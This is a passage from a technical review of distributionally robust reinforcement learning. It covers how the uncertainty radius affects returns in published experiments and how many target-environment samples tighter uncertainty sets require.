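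Policies were also trained on cart-pole with a pole length of 0.75 and tested on other lengths. DQN-URBE had the best returns at 0.75 and at longer lengths. When the length changed to 1.25 during training, DQN-URBE recovered its full return, but the ordinary robust network did not. Since DQN-URBE's uncertainty set never moves, its gains on the grid and on cart-pole come from exploration, and the evidence for updating the set itself is limited to the seven-state problem.

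## What experiments show as the radius grows

Most of the evidence so far that a large radius wastes return comes from small worked examples. Experiments with trained policies can test whether this happens in practice, but their results are harder to interpret. A policy trained with a large radius may get a low return because the robust policy for that set is too cautious, or because the learning algorithm never found the robust policy. Excess caution is a reason to use a smaller or better-shaped set, but a training failure is only a reason to use a better algorithm.

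### Sweeps of the training radius

The simplest sweep is in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, which uses a game for four agents. Each agent picks a safe or a risky action. If a share $\rho$ of the team takes the risky one, the whole team falls into a trap with probability $(0.6 + s)\rho$, where $s$ is the shift and is zero in the source. A team that avoids the trap earns more, on average, the more risks it took. The researchers trained policies at six radii and ran each in the source and at a shift of 0.4, with three random seeds and 50 runs per seed:

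| Training radius | Return in the source | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

Robust training reduced the return in the source by about 8% and multiplied the return under the shift by seven. The ordinary policy's return collapses under the shift because a team in which everyone gambles falls into the trap with probability 0.6 in the source and with certainty at a shift of 0.4. The loss in the source is uncertain because the spreads are wide. In a longer evaluation with 200 runs per seed, the loss was 14% (0.338 against 0.392), and the robust and ordinary policies had the same return at a shift of about 0.1.

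Both columns are flat from a radius of 0.2 upwards, so there is no sign of growing over-conservatism. This is partly because the uncertainty set lets the adversary move probability only between outcomes that an action can already reach in the source, so a team that plays entirely safe cannot end up in the trap at any radius. An unrestricted total variation ball would let the adversary attack the safe action too. The set was also useful without containing the target. When everyone gambles, the shift of 0.4 moves 0.4 of the probability, which puts the target outside a ball of radius 0.2, yet the return at that radius was almost as high as at larger ones.

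Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, found larger gains on cart-pole. Their algorithm uses one kind of neural network to estimate the value of each action and another to estimate $\alpha$ in the total variation formula for each state and action. They trained policies at radii from 0 to 0.6 and changed the task only at test time, by replacing some of the controller's actions with random ones, weakening the push on the cart, or changing the length of the pole. Policies trained at a radius of 0.6 earned 60% to 160% more reward than those trained at 0.2 under random actions, 30% to 80% more under weaker pushes, and 50% to 150% more with other pole lengths. The gains levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6, the highest radius they tried. A large radius did not reduce performance in the source either, since the policy trained at 0.5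 scored close to the maximum of 500 at every pole length, including the one it trained on.

In theory, though, the radius should make no difference to the best policy for this task. The standard cart-pole simulator is deterministic once a run has started. A total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ around a deterministic transition is identical to a contamination set with $R = \sigma$, and the robust policy for that set is the best ordinary policy with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$. The reward is 1 per step until the pole falls, so at every discount factor above zero the best policy keeps the pole up longest. A radius of 0.6 cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to fewer than two, but the same policies remain optimal.

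Any policy that never drops the pole is optimal. Many policies meet this condition, and they can behave very differently when the pole is longer or the push weaker. The one a network finds depends on its training, so the gains from a larger radius must come from the learning process. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Widening the second network from 64 to 256 units per layer raised returns by 40% to 250%, as large an effect as tripling the radius. Under random actions, an exact solver for a version of cart-pole with discrete states, given the same radius of 0.6, earned only a fifth to a half as much as the networks.

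The published pseudocode trains the second network to push the worst-case correction to within a small margin of zero. When the correction is zero, the update is ordinary Q-learning at every radius, so if the code matches the pseudocode, the experiment is weak evidence about robust policies of any radius.

### A fixed radius against a growing shift

Another design keeps the policy fixed and varies the target environment. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-step task in which the first decision matters most. The boldest of five actions has a probability of 0.5 of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The most cautious action reaches that state with a probability of only 0.1, but it gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and usually leads to another small reward. The target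 environment moves a fraction $q$ of the probability of reaching the high-reward state to a dead end.

The ordinary policy takes the bold action. With the total variation radius of 0.5 that the researchers chose, the robust policy takes the cautious one. Their transition probabilities give the expected returns exactly:

$$\text{ordinary: } 1.112 - q \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } 0.624 - 0.2\,q$$

The lines cross at $q \approx 0.61$, which agrees with He and colleagues, who found that every robust policy they trained beat the ordinary one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. With no shift, the robust policy earns 0.488 less than the ordinary one, a loss of 44% of the available return. At $q = 1$ it earns 0.424 and the ordinary policy earns 0.112. Averaged evenly over the sweep, the ordinary policy earns 0.61 and the robust one 0.52, so the result favours robust training only for a designer who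 thinks large shifts are likely.

This calculation uses no learning algorithm, so the 44% loss comes from the robust policy itself. The robust policy is the same as the ordinary one and loses nothing in the source until the radius reaches about 0.36, where it switches to the cautious action and loses the full 0.488. The target at the crossing point is 0.31 from the source in total variation, so a ball just large enough to contain it would still produce the ordinary policy.

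The researchers also tested their method on Frozen Lake, where the agent slipped sideways a tenth of the time in the source environment. In the target environments it also moved in the opposite direction with a probability of up to 0.3, and the robust policies did better than the ordinary one in most of them.

A third experiment in the same paper shows how a large radius can make the robust policy harder to learn. The learner explores only the source environment, but the worst-case environment in the ball may often lead to states that the source rarely reaches. In the test task, the probability of reaching a critical state, where one of ten actions is correct, is $b$ in the source and $b + 1/3$ in the worst case. If $b = 0.01$, the learner visits the state about ten times in a thousand training episodes, roughly once per action, while the worst-case environment leads there in about a third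 of episodes. The learned policies fell further below the best robust return as $b$ shrank.

He and colleagues measure this difficulty by the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the worst case visits a state to how often the source does. In the task above the ratio is $3 + 1/b$, or 103 at $b = 0.01$. They prove that the learner's total shortfall during training grows with the square root of the ratio, and that no algorithm can avoid this. A larger radius allows a larger ratio. Shi and colleagues found that a total variation radius can reduce the number of samples needed, but their learner could sample any state and action at will, so the two results are compatible.

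### Raising the radius during training

If some of the loss comes from training, a learner might do better by starting with a small radius and enlarging it. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner's progress set the pace. They use a Kullback–Leibler ball, for which the worst-case value of the next state is

$$\max_{\eta > 0} \Big\{ -\eta \log \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[ e^{-V(s')/\eta} \big] - \eta\,\sigma \Big\}$$

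The best $\eta$ acts as the price of robustness, since enlarging the radius by a small amount lowers this value by $\eta$ times that amount. Over a whole run the price adds up to $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bar\eta$, where $\bar\eta$ is the average of $\eta$ over the states and actions visited. A neural network estimates $\eta$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the radius:

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t - c\Big( \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\eta \;-\; 2\omega\,(\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_t) \Big)$$

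Here $c$ is a step size, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the radius the designer finally wants and $\omega$ sets how strongly the rule pulls towards it. A high price slows the growth of the radius or reverses it. The rule comes to rest when the two terms balance, at

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\max} - \frac{\gamma\,\bar\eta}{2\omega(1-\gamma)}$$

which is below $\sigma_{\max}$ unless the price is zero. The final policy may therefore face a smaller set than a policy trained with the full radius throughout. The convergence theorem in the paper contains a related gap, which more training does not remove.

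The experiments used four simulated robots and three standard learning algorithms (PPO, DDPG and SAC), with five seeds each and $\sigma_{\max} = 1$. The table gives some of the returns when each physical parameter, such as mass or friction, varied by up to 10% at test time:

| Robot and algorithm | No robustness | Radius 1 throughout | Steady rise from 0 to 1 | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1083 | 529 | 894 | 1280 |
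| Hopper, DDPG | 675 | 815 | 1067 | 993 |
| Walker, PPO | 1625 | 477 | 896 | 2015 |
| Walker, DDPG | 792 | 800 | 472 | 1447 |
| Walker, SAC | 4130 | 4001 | 3500 | 5212 |

With PPO, a constant radius of 1 halved the hopper's return and cut the walker's by 71%. The ordinary PPO policy also outperformed the robust one on both robots at every level of every disturbance, up to 50% changes in the physical parameters. The same radius did not reduce DDPG's return and raised it by a fifth on the hopper. The optimal robust policy depends on the environment and the uncertainty set, not on the training algorithm, so robustness alone cannot explain PPO's loss. Raising the radius steadily to the same final value also recovered much of that loss, although it did not do the same for the other two algorithms on the walker.

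Like cart-pole, these simulators are deterministic once a run has started, and a Kullback–Leibler ball around an outcome that is certain contains only that outcome. The robust policy should therefore be the same as the ordinary one at any radius, and the best $\eta$ should be zero. But a network that outputs a positive $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\sigma$ from the value of every next state, so a large radius adds a penalty that the exact solution would not have. Unless the training added randomness to the simulators, all the return lost at a fixed radius of 1 was due to a failure of training.

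Satheesh and colleagues report that self-paced training earned 24.1% more reward on average than the alternatives and beat the ordinary learners in most tests. But the uncertainty set excludes every disturbed environment in the tests, so the gains do not come from covering those environments. They may come from a smaller final radius, the order of training, or the penalty itself. Comparing self-paced training with training at a constant radius equal to its final one would help to separate these explanations.

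### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

A designer can limit how much damage the adversary does in each situation instead of changing one radius for the whole environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) motivates this with the example of a narrow bridge. If the learner has to cross the bridge, a full-strength attack there makes crossing impossible, so the learner never reaches the goal and gets no feedback to improve on. If there is a detour, a strong attack near the bridge is useful because the policy learns to go around.

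They define an attack by how much of the achievable return it leaves. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the best return available after an action in the source, $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best return available against the strongest attack in the set, and $Q_\xi(s,a)$ the best return available against the attack $\xi$. The attack preserves a share $\lambda$ of the reward if

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \lambda\,\big[\, Q_0(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \,\big]$$

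Setting $\lambda = 0$ allows every attack in the set, and setting $\lambda = 1$ allows none that lowers the best available return.

In the one-step example with a radius of 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.9 in the source and 0 in the worst case, while the safe action is worth 0.6 in the source and 0.06 in the worst case. If the attack reduces value as much as the definition allows, the risky action is worth $0.9\lambda$ and the safe one $0.06 + 0.54\lambda$, so the policy takes the risky action whenever $\lambda$ is above one sixth. That policy loses nothing if Good becomes Fine, but it earns nothing if Good becomes Bad, so it no longer has the worst-case guarantee that justified the large set.

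Schott and colleagues compare three planners on a small grid with one goal and several cells that end the run with a reward of −1. Ordinary value iteration and their version with $\lambda = 0.3$ both reach the goal, while robust value iteration with a fairly large uncertainty set avoids the path to it altogether. Value iteration computes the policy directly from the model, so this avoidance is a property of the robust policy rather than a failure to learn. The version with $\lambda = 0.3$ reaches the goal because its objective gives some weight to source performance.

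If the set is so large that the strongest attack reduces every action to the same minimal value, preserving a share of the reward keeps the actions in the same order as in the source, and the ordinary policy is optimal again. Schott and colleagues therefore stress that the set needs a sensible size and shape even with their rule, because only differences between the worst cases can steer a policy towards a safer route.

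For larger problems, their algorithm separates the direction of an attack from its strength. A neural network learns to predict the return from each state and action at each strength, and training uses these predictions to choose a strength that leaves the required share of the return. Policies trained with intermediate values of $\lambda$ withstood a wide range of disturbances, kept their performance in the source environment, and outperformed policies trained at a fixed radius or at randomly drawn radii. Weaker attacks preserve the feedback a learner needs, but they also change the policy that training aims for, so both effects contribute to this advantage.

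### How the experimenters chose radii and targets

A designer has to pick the radius before seeing the target, and the cart-pole study did not fully reproduce this constraint. Ghosh and colleagues compared their method with its rivals at a radius of 0.6 for random actions and 0.5 for weaker pushes and other pole lengths. They write that they chose the radius by performance in the source environment, but all three tests share one source, so that rule alone would give a single radius. They also set a second parameter separately for each disturbance and reported the best setting. The choice of radius matters less in the four-agent game, where any value from 0.2 to 0.5 gave about the same result.

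He et al. also tuned the radius for Frozen Lake. Their final values, 0.15 for total variation and 0.5 for chi-squared, are not among the candidates listed in the paper. Even a radius set from the true distance to the target can perform poorly, as it did in the cart-pole comparison by Awad et al.

Like the target in the recycling-robot experiment, most of these targets are harder versions of the source, with more traps, more dead ends, weaker motors or noisier control. None of the sweeps varies the distance to a target that is almost as good as the source, like the one where Good becomes Fine. The closest substitute is the unshifted source, where the measured losses range from zero on cart-pole to 44% in the three-step task.

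All the sweeps took place in simulation, where the experimenter decides which parameters change and by how much. On a real robot, unmodelled differences may change many transitions at once, in ways the experimenter did not choose. The hardware test of SPiDR compared it with ordinary domain randomisation, so it does not show how the return on a real robot changes with the radius.

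## How much target data a smaller set needs

A ball around an estimate of the target kernel can be smaller than a ball around the source kernel, but only after the designer has recorded enough target transitions. For small problems, a standard inequality gives how many are needed. The number is modest when the shift may be large, which is when source-centred sets are most over-conservative, and it grows quickly as the possible shift gets smaller.

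### The break-even point

Take a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, and suppose the designer records $n$ target transitions at each of the 40 state-action pairs. The observed frequencies $\hat p$ at a pair become the centre of its ball. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that, for any distribution $p$ over $S$ outcomes,

$$\Pr\Big[ \sum_{s'} |\hat p(s') - p(s')| \ge \varepsilon \Big] \;\le\; (2^S - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

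The total variation distance is half of this sum. For all 40 balls to contain the target together with probability 95%, each may fail with probability at most $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. With $S = 10$ the factor in front is 1,022, and solving for the radius gives

$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 1022 + \ln 800}{2n}} \approx \frac{2.61}{\sqrt n}$$

A source-centred ball that covers a shift of at most $d$ needs a radius of $d$. The target-centred ball becomes smaller once $n$ exceeds $6.81/d^2$:

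| Largest possible shift $d$ | Samples per pair | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 360 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 760 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 3,040 |
| 0.1 | 681 | 27,240 |
| 0.05 | 2,723 | 108,920 |

If a robot makes one transition a minute, collecting enough data for a radius of 0.3 takes about two days, and a radius of 0.1 takes 19 days. The counts depend on the inequality used. The distribution-based radius of Wang, Xiong and Zou is $2.89/\sqrt n$ here, which raises the counts for 0.3 and 0.1 to 93 and 836 per pair.

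The $d$ in the table is the designer's bound on the shift, which may be much larger than the true shift. If the designer knows only that the target lies within 0.6 of the source, the break-even point is 19 samples per pair, even if the true shift is 0.1.

The number of samples needed also grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the radius is $18.8/\sqrt n$, so matching a source-centred radius of 0.3 takes 3,919 samples at each of 10,000 state-action pairs, or 39 million in all.

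The designer can choose the uncertainty set separately for each state-action pair, using either the smaller ball or the intersection of the two, which is one of the combinations Zhang and colleagues list for several sources. Pairs with plenty of target data then get tighter sets, and the others keep the radius $d$.

A smaller ball also may not change the policy immediately. In the one-step example, with four possible next states and two actions, the target-centred radius after $n$ attempts at each action is $1.78/\sqrt n$, which drops below the source-centred radius of 0.9 at $n = 4$. But the robust policy takes the better, risky action only if the estimated probability of Fine is high enough to give that action the higher worst-case value. This happens about two-thirds of the time with four attempts at each action and 96% of the time with 20.

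### Fewer unknowns

The factor $2^S - 2$ allows for errors in every direction. If the designer knows that each action can lead to only two states, the factor falls from 1,022 to 2, and a radius of 0.1 requires 369 samples per state-action pair instead of 681.

Low-dimensional structure also reduces the target data needed. With the $\sqrt{\mathsf{d}_0/n}$ radius of Awad and colleagues, halving the number of unknown parameters halves the samples needed for a given radius. Under the more cautious rate in their appendix, it cuts them to a quarter. The designer still has to collect that many samples at each state-action pair.

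The saving is much larger when the state-action pairs share an unknown parameter. Suppose every action slips with the same unknown probability, and the designer knows where a slip leads. Every transition then helps to estimate that probability, and by Hoeffding's inequality 185 transitions in total are enough for a radius of 0.1, which is less than 1% of 27,240. But if the slip probability is different on one stretch of floor, data from the rest of the floor will give a precise but incorrect estimate for that stretch.

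Value-function-based radii need fewer samples too, but they give up the requirement that the set contain the target.

### Pairs that the data never show

With six samples or fewer, the radius $2.61/\sqrt n$ exceeds 1, so the ball contains every distribution. Wang, Xiong and Zou accept a ball this large. In their estimated model, an action never tried in a state has zero reward and leaves the state unchanged, so the policy avoids it. Awad and colleagues instead default to the source distribution or a uniform one, which keeps the action available. No target sample supports that guess, and it can be far off. For example, a uniform distribution over ten states is 0.9 away from one that always leads to the same state.

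Avoiding unseen actions also makes the policy cautious. If the warehouse data come from a previous robot that always took the corridor, they contain no attempts at the ramp. The learned policy will take the corridor too, and will lose 3.6 per run if the real ramp topples the robot only 6% of the time. Wang, Xiong and Zou's guarantee allows this loss because it compares the learned policy only with policies whose actions the data cover.

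Uneven data also raise the totals in the table. If a pair accounts for one transition in a thousand, collecting 681 samples of it takes about 681,000 transitions.

### Estimating the shift from the same data

The break-even calculation assumes that $d$ is known. A designer without outside knowledge of $d$ would have to estimate it from target data, and Awad and colleagues point to statistical estimators of the distance between two distributions.

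The obvious estimate of the shift is the distance $\hat d$ between the frequencies observed in the target and the source probabilities. It is biased upwards when data are scarce. Suppose the source and target are identical and lead to each of ten states with probability 0.1. The true shift is zero, but the estimate averages 0.35 after ten samples and 0.12 after 100.

Estimating the shift from target data also doesn't make the source-centred ball less conservative than the target-centred one. A valid upper bound on the shift must add the estimation error $\sigma_n$ to the estimate $\hat d$. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius $\hat d + \sigma_n$ around the source contains the whole target-centred ball of radius $\sigma_n$, so its worst case is never better. A bound on the shift is useful only if it comes from somewhere else, such as engineering tolerances.

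Better estimators exist, but the improvement is limited. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance*, showed that the best possible estimator with $n$ samples does about as well as the obvious one with $n \ln n$. At 681 samples, this reduces the error by a factor of roughly 2.6, ignoring constants. The best estimator still needs more than about $S/\ln S$ samples to be accurate at all, while the obvious one needs more than about $S$.

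Total variation distance is harder to estimate when states are continuous. Jiao and colleagues cite an older theorem about the error rate of the best classifier, which is a simple function of this distance. The theorem implies that for every estimator and every sample size, there are two distributions for which the expected error in the estimated distance is nearly 0.5. In the worst case, then, no estimator does meaningfully better than always answering 0.5. Estimating the total variation shift for a robot with continuous positions and speeds therefore requires some assumption about smoothness.

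### What the data cannot confirm

A finite dataset cannot prove that an uncertainty set contains the target distribution unless the set contains every possible distribution. For any $n$ transitions observed from one state-action pair, a distribution that follows the observed frequencies half the time and leads to the worst state otherwise could have produced the same data. Its probability of doing so is at least $2^{-n}$ times that of the observed frequencies. This factor is negligible after 681 samples, but it is positive for every finite $n$.

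The designer gets a confidence level, which holds only if the samples are independent draws from the transition kernel that will apply when the policy runs. If a robot records its data in summer and works through the winter, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, and the data contain no sign of the problem.

A designer can use data to show that a claimed bound is false, but this takes many samples. Suppose the designer believes that the shift is at most 0.1 when it is really 0.3. To be sure of detecting the error, the estimated distance has to exceed 0.1 by more than its margin $\sigma_n$. This requires $\sigma_n$ to be below 0.1, which takes 681 samples of the shifted pair. With that many samples at every pair, the designer could draw a ball of radius 0.1 around the target and would not need the claimed bound.

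### What source data can add

A designer with target data might still hope that abundant source data will reduce the amount needed. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case they don't. Their learner has a dataset from the source and can act in the target, and it has to find a policy whose return in the target is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For problems with $H$ steps, some pairs of source and target require on the order of

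$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

target samples. A learner with no source data needs the same number, apart from constants and logarithms.

Knowing an upper bound on the shift does not help much. The theorem holds even if the learner knows that the target lies within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the source, as long as $\alpha$ is at least $48\varepsilon/H^2$. For 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that threshold is 0.0024. The best policy for the source loses at most $\alpha H^2$ in the target, so the learner needs no target data when $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon/H^2$. The two thresholds differ by only a factor of 48. The hard targets differ from the source by just enough to matter at accuracy $\varepsilon$, and telling them apart takes as many samples as learning from scratch.

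An upper bound still guarantees a robust policy a minimum level of performance without any target data. The theorem is about improving a decent policy to a nearly optimal one.

What does help is a *lower* bound on the shift. Qu and colleagues assume that at each state-action pair the source and target are either identical or at least $\beta$ apart. Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the target until it can tell which pairs differ, then collects further data only for those pairs and relies on the source for the rest. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of pairs that differ, the number of target samples is of order

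$$\frac{H^3 |\mathcal{B}|}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{(\rho\beta)^2}$$

The second term counts the target samples needed to find the shifted pairs, and it does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For every pair, some policy must reach it at some step with probability at least $\rho$, the reachability constant. The source dataset must also contain many samples of every pair. With several sources, a pair needs further target data only if all the sources are inaccurate at that pair.

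In the problem with 10 states, suppose that the designer knows the source exactly and that any shift is at least 0.3. Then 303 samples per pair are enough to tell shifted pairs from unshifted ones with 95% confidence, because the estimated distance will be below 0.15 for an unshifted pair and above 0.15 for a shifted one. The designer can then set the radius to zero for the unshifted pairs, which no amount of target data alone would justify.

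HySRL discards the source data when $\rho\beta \le \varepsilon\sqrt{S/H}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, $S$ the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. With 16 states, 20 steps, $\beta = 0.45$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it uses the source data only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.05, which is small compared with a return that can reach 20. According to this theory, source data help only when the designer wants a very accurate policy.

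Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, where the target had three traps that the source lacked. HySRL found the best policy with about a million target samples, and a leading method that used only target data converged more slowly. Setting $\beta$ to 0.45 when its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4 did little harm. A million samples is about 15,600 per state-action pair, whereas Weissman's inequality gives a radius of 0.1 for this grid after 913 samples per pair.

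### Collecting target data by interaction

The counts so far assume that the designer can sample every state-action pair at will, but a real robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. Online robust learning studies this case. The learner acts in one environment, estimates its transition kernel, and looks for the robust policy for a ball around that kernel. If that environment is the target, the ball covers only later changes. Most of the algorithms use an exploration bonus, which leads the learner to try unseen pairs rather than avoid them.

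The guarantees depend on the distance used to define the uncertainty set and on extra conditions. For total variation, He and colleagues need a limit $C$ on their ratio of worst-case to ordinary visits. Without such a limit, the problem can be intractable. They construct cases with $A$ actions in which $C = 4^A$ and the total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows as $2^A\sqrt K$. With ten actions, the factor $2^A$ is about 1,000.

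Earlier work on total variation avoided the difficulty by assuming fail states, which give no reward and lead only to each other. The adversary then always pushes the system towards failure, where no action matters. The warehouse fits this assumption because a toppled robot has no decisions left to make, so it needn't learn how to act in that state.

In 2026 Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, dropped both conditions for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls, though the second kind brings a condition of its own:

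| Result | Ball | Condition | Target transitions, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Total variation | Limit $C$ on the visitation ratio | $C S^3 A H^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chi-squared | None | $(1+\sigma) S A H^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Kullback–Leibler | Every possible transition has probability above $P_{\min}$ | $e^{2H^2} S A H^5/(P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$ |

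The chi-squared result matches a lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. The Kullback–Leibler result contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about 66 million for a horizon of $H = 3$ steps and has 348 digits for $H = 20$.

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, a longer version of the work, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) claim that rarely visited states cause no difficulty for chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler balls. For chi-squared this is nearly right. Raising the probability of a state from 0.0001 to 0.5 requires a radius of about 2,500, against 0.5 in total variation, and the sample requirement grows with the radius. For Kullback–Leibler the same change requires a radius of only 3.9. Their lower bound for that ball grows as $1/P_{\min}$, so the amount of data needed still depends on the rarest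 transitions.

For problems too large for a table, Ghosh and colleagues prove in their cart-pole study that the shortfall need not grow with the number of states or actions, but depends on how complicated the class of value functions is. For total variation, they also assume that the worst-case kernels never reach a state that the learner's environment never reaches. This assumption rules out a later change like the one from Good to Fine.

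These guarantees require far more data than the concentration bound. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the ORVIT limit on the total shortfall over $K$ episodes is about $2{,}650\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since no episode can lose more than 20, the limit is uninformative until $K$ passes about 17,600 episodes, or 352,000 transitions. The limit is this large partly because the theory lets the kernel differ at every step, which multiplies the unknowns by 20. In practice a learner may do much better than its guarantee. But it makes its mistakes in the target, and if the designer wanted a cautious policy because mistakes there are harmful, learning by interaction causes some of that harm before the policy is ready.

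### When the source model is no longer needed

A designer who wants a certified lower bound on performance no longer needs the source-centred ball once the target-centred ball lies inside it at every state-action pair the policy might use. With $d = 0.3$, this takes at most 303 samples at a pair that has not shifted, because the target-centred ball then has radius 0.15 and the estimate at its centre is within 0.15 of the source. A larger true shift requires more samples, up to 2,723 if the target lies 0.2 from the source.

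For a designer who only wants a good policy, the theory of learning from recorded data gives a rough estimate of how much is needed. With data spread evenly over the 40 pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, the leading term in the value-function-based result of Wang, Xiong and Zou is $40{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss in return. The largest possible return is 10, so keeping the loss to a tenth of that takes about 1,000 samples per pair, and keeping it to 0.1 takes 100,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the loss to a tenth of the largest return takes 10,000 per pair. The constants are large, so these figures are more useful for seeing how the requirement scales than as data budgets.

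With less target data than this, the source still fills gaps. In the HYDRO experiments on simulated robots, a simulator still improved the policy when there were 100,000 target transitions. With more target data, the source remains useful mainly for state-action pairs that are too dangerous or too rare to record, such as a fully loaded robot on an icy ramp. For those pairs, the designer again has to use a ball around the source, with a radius that no target data can check.
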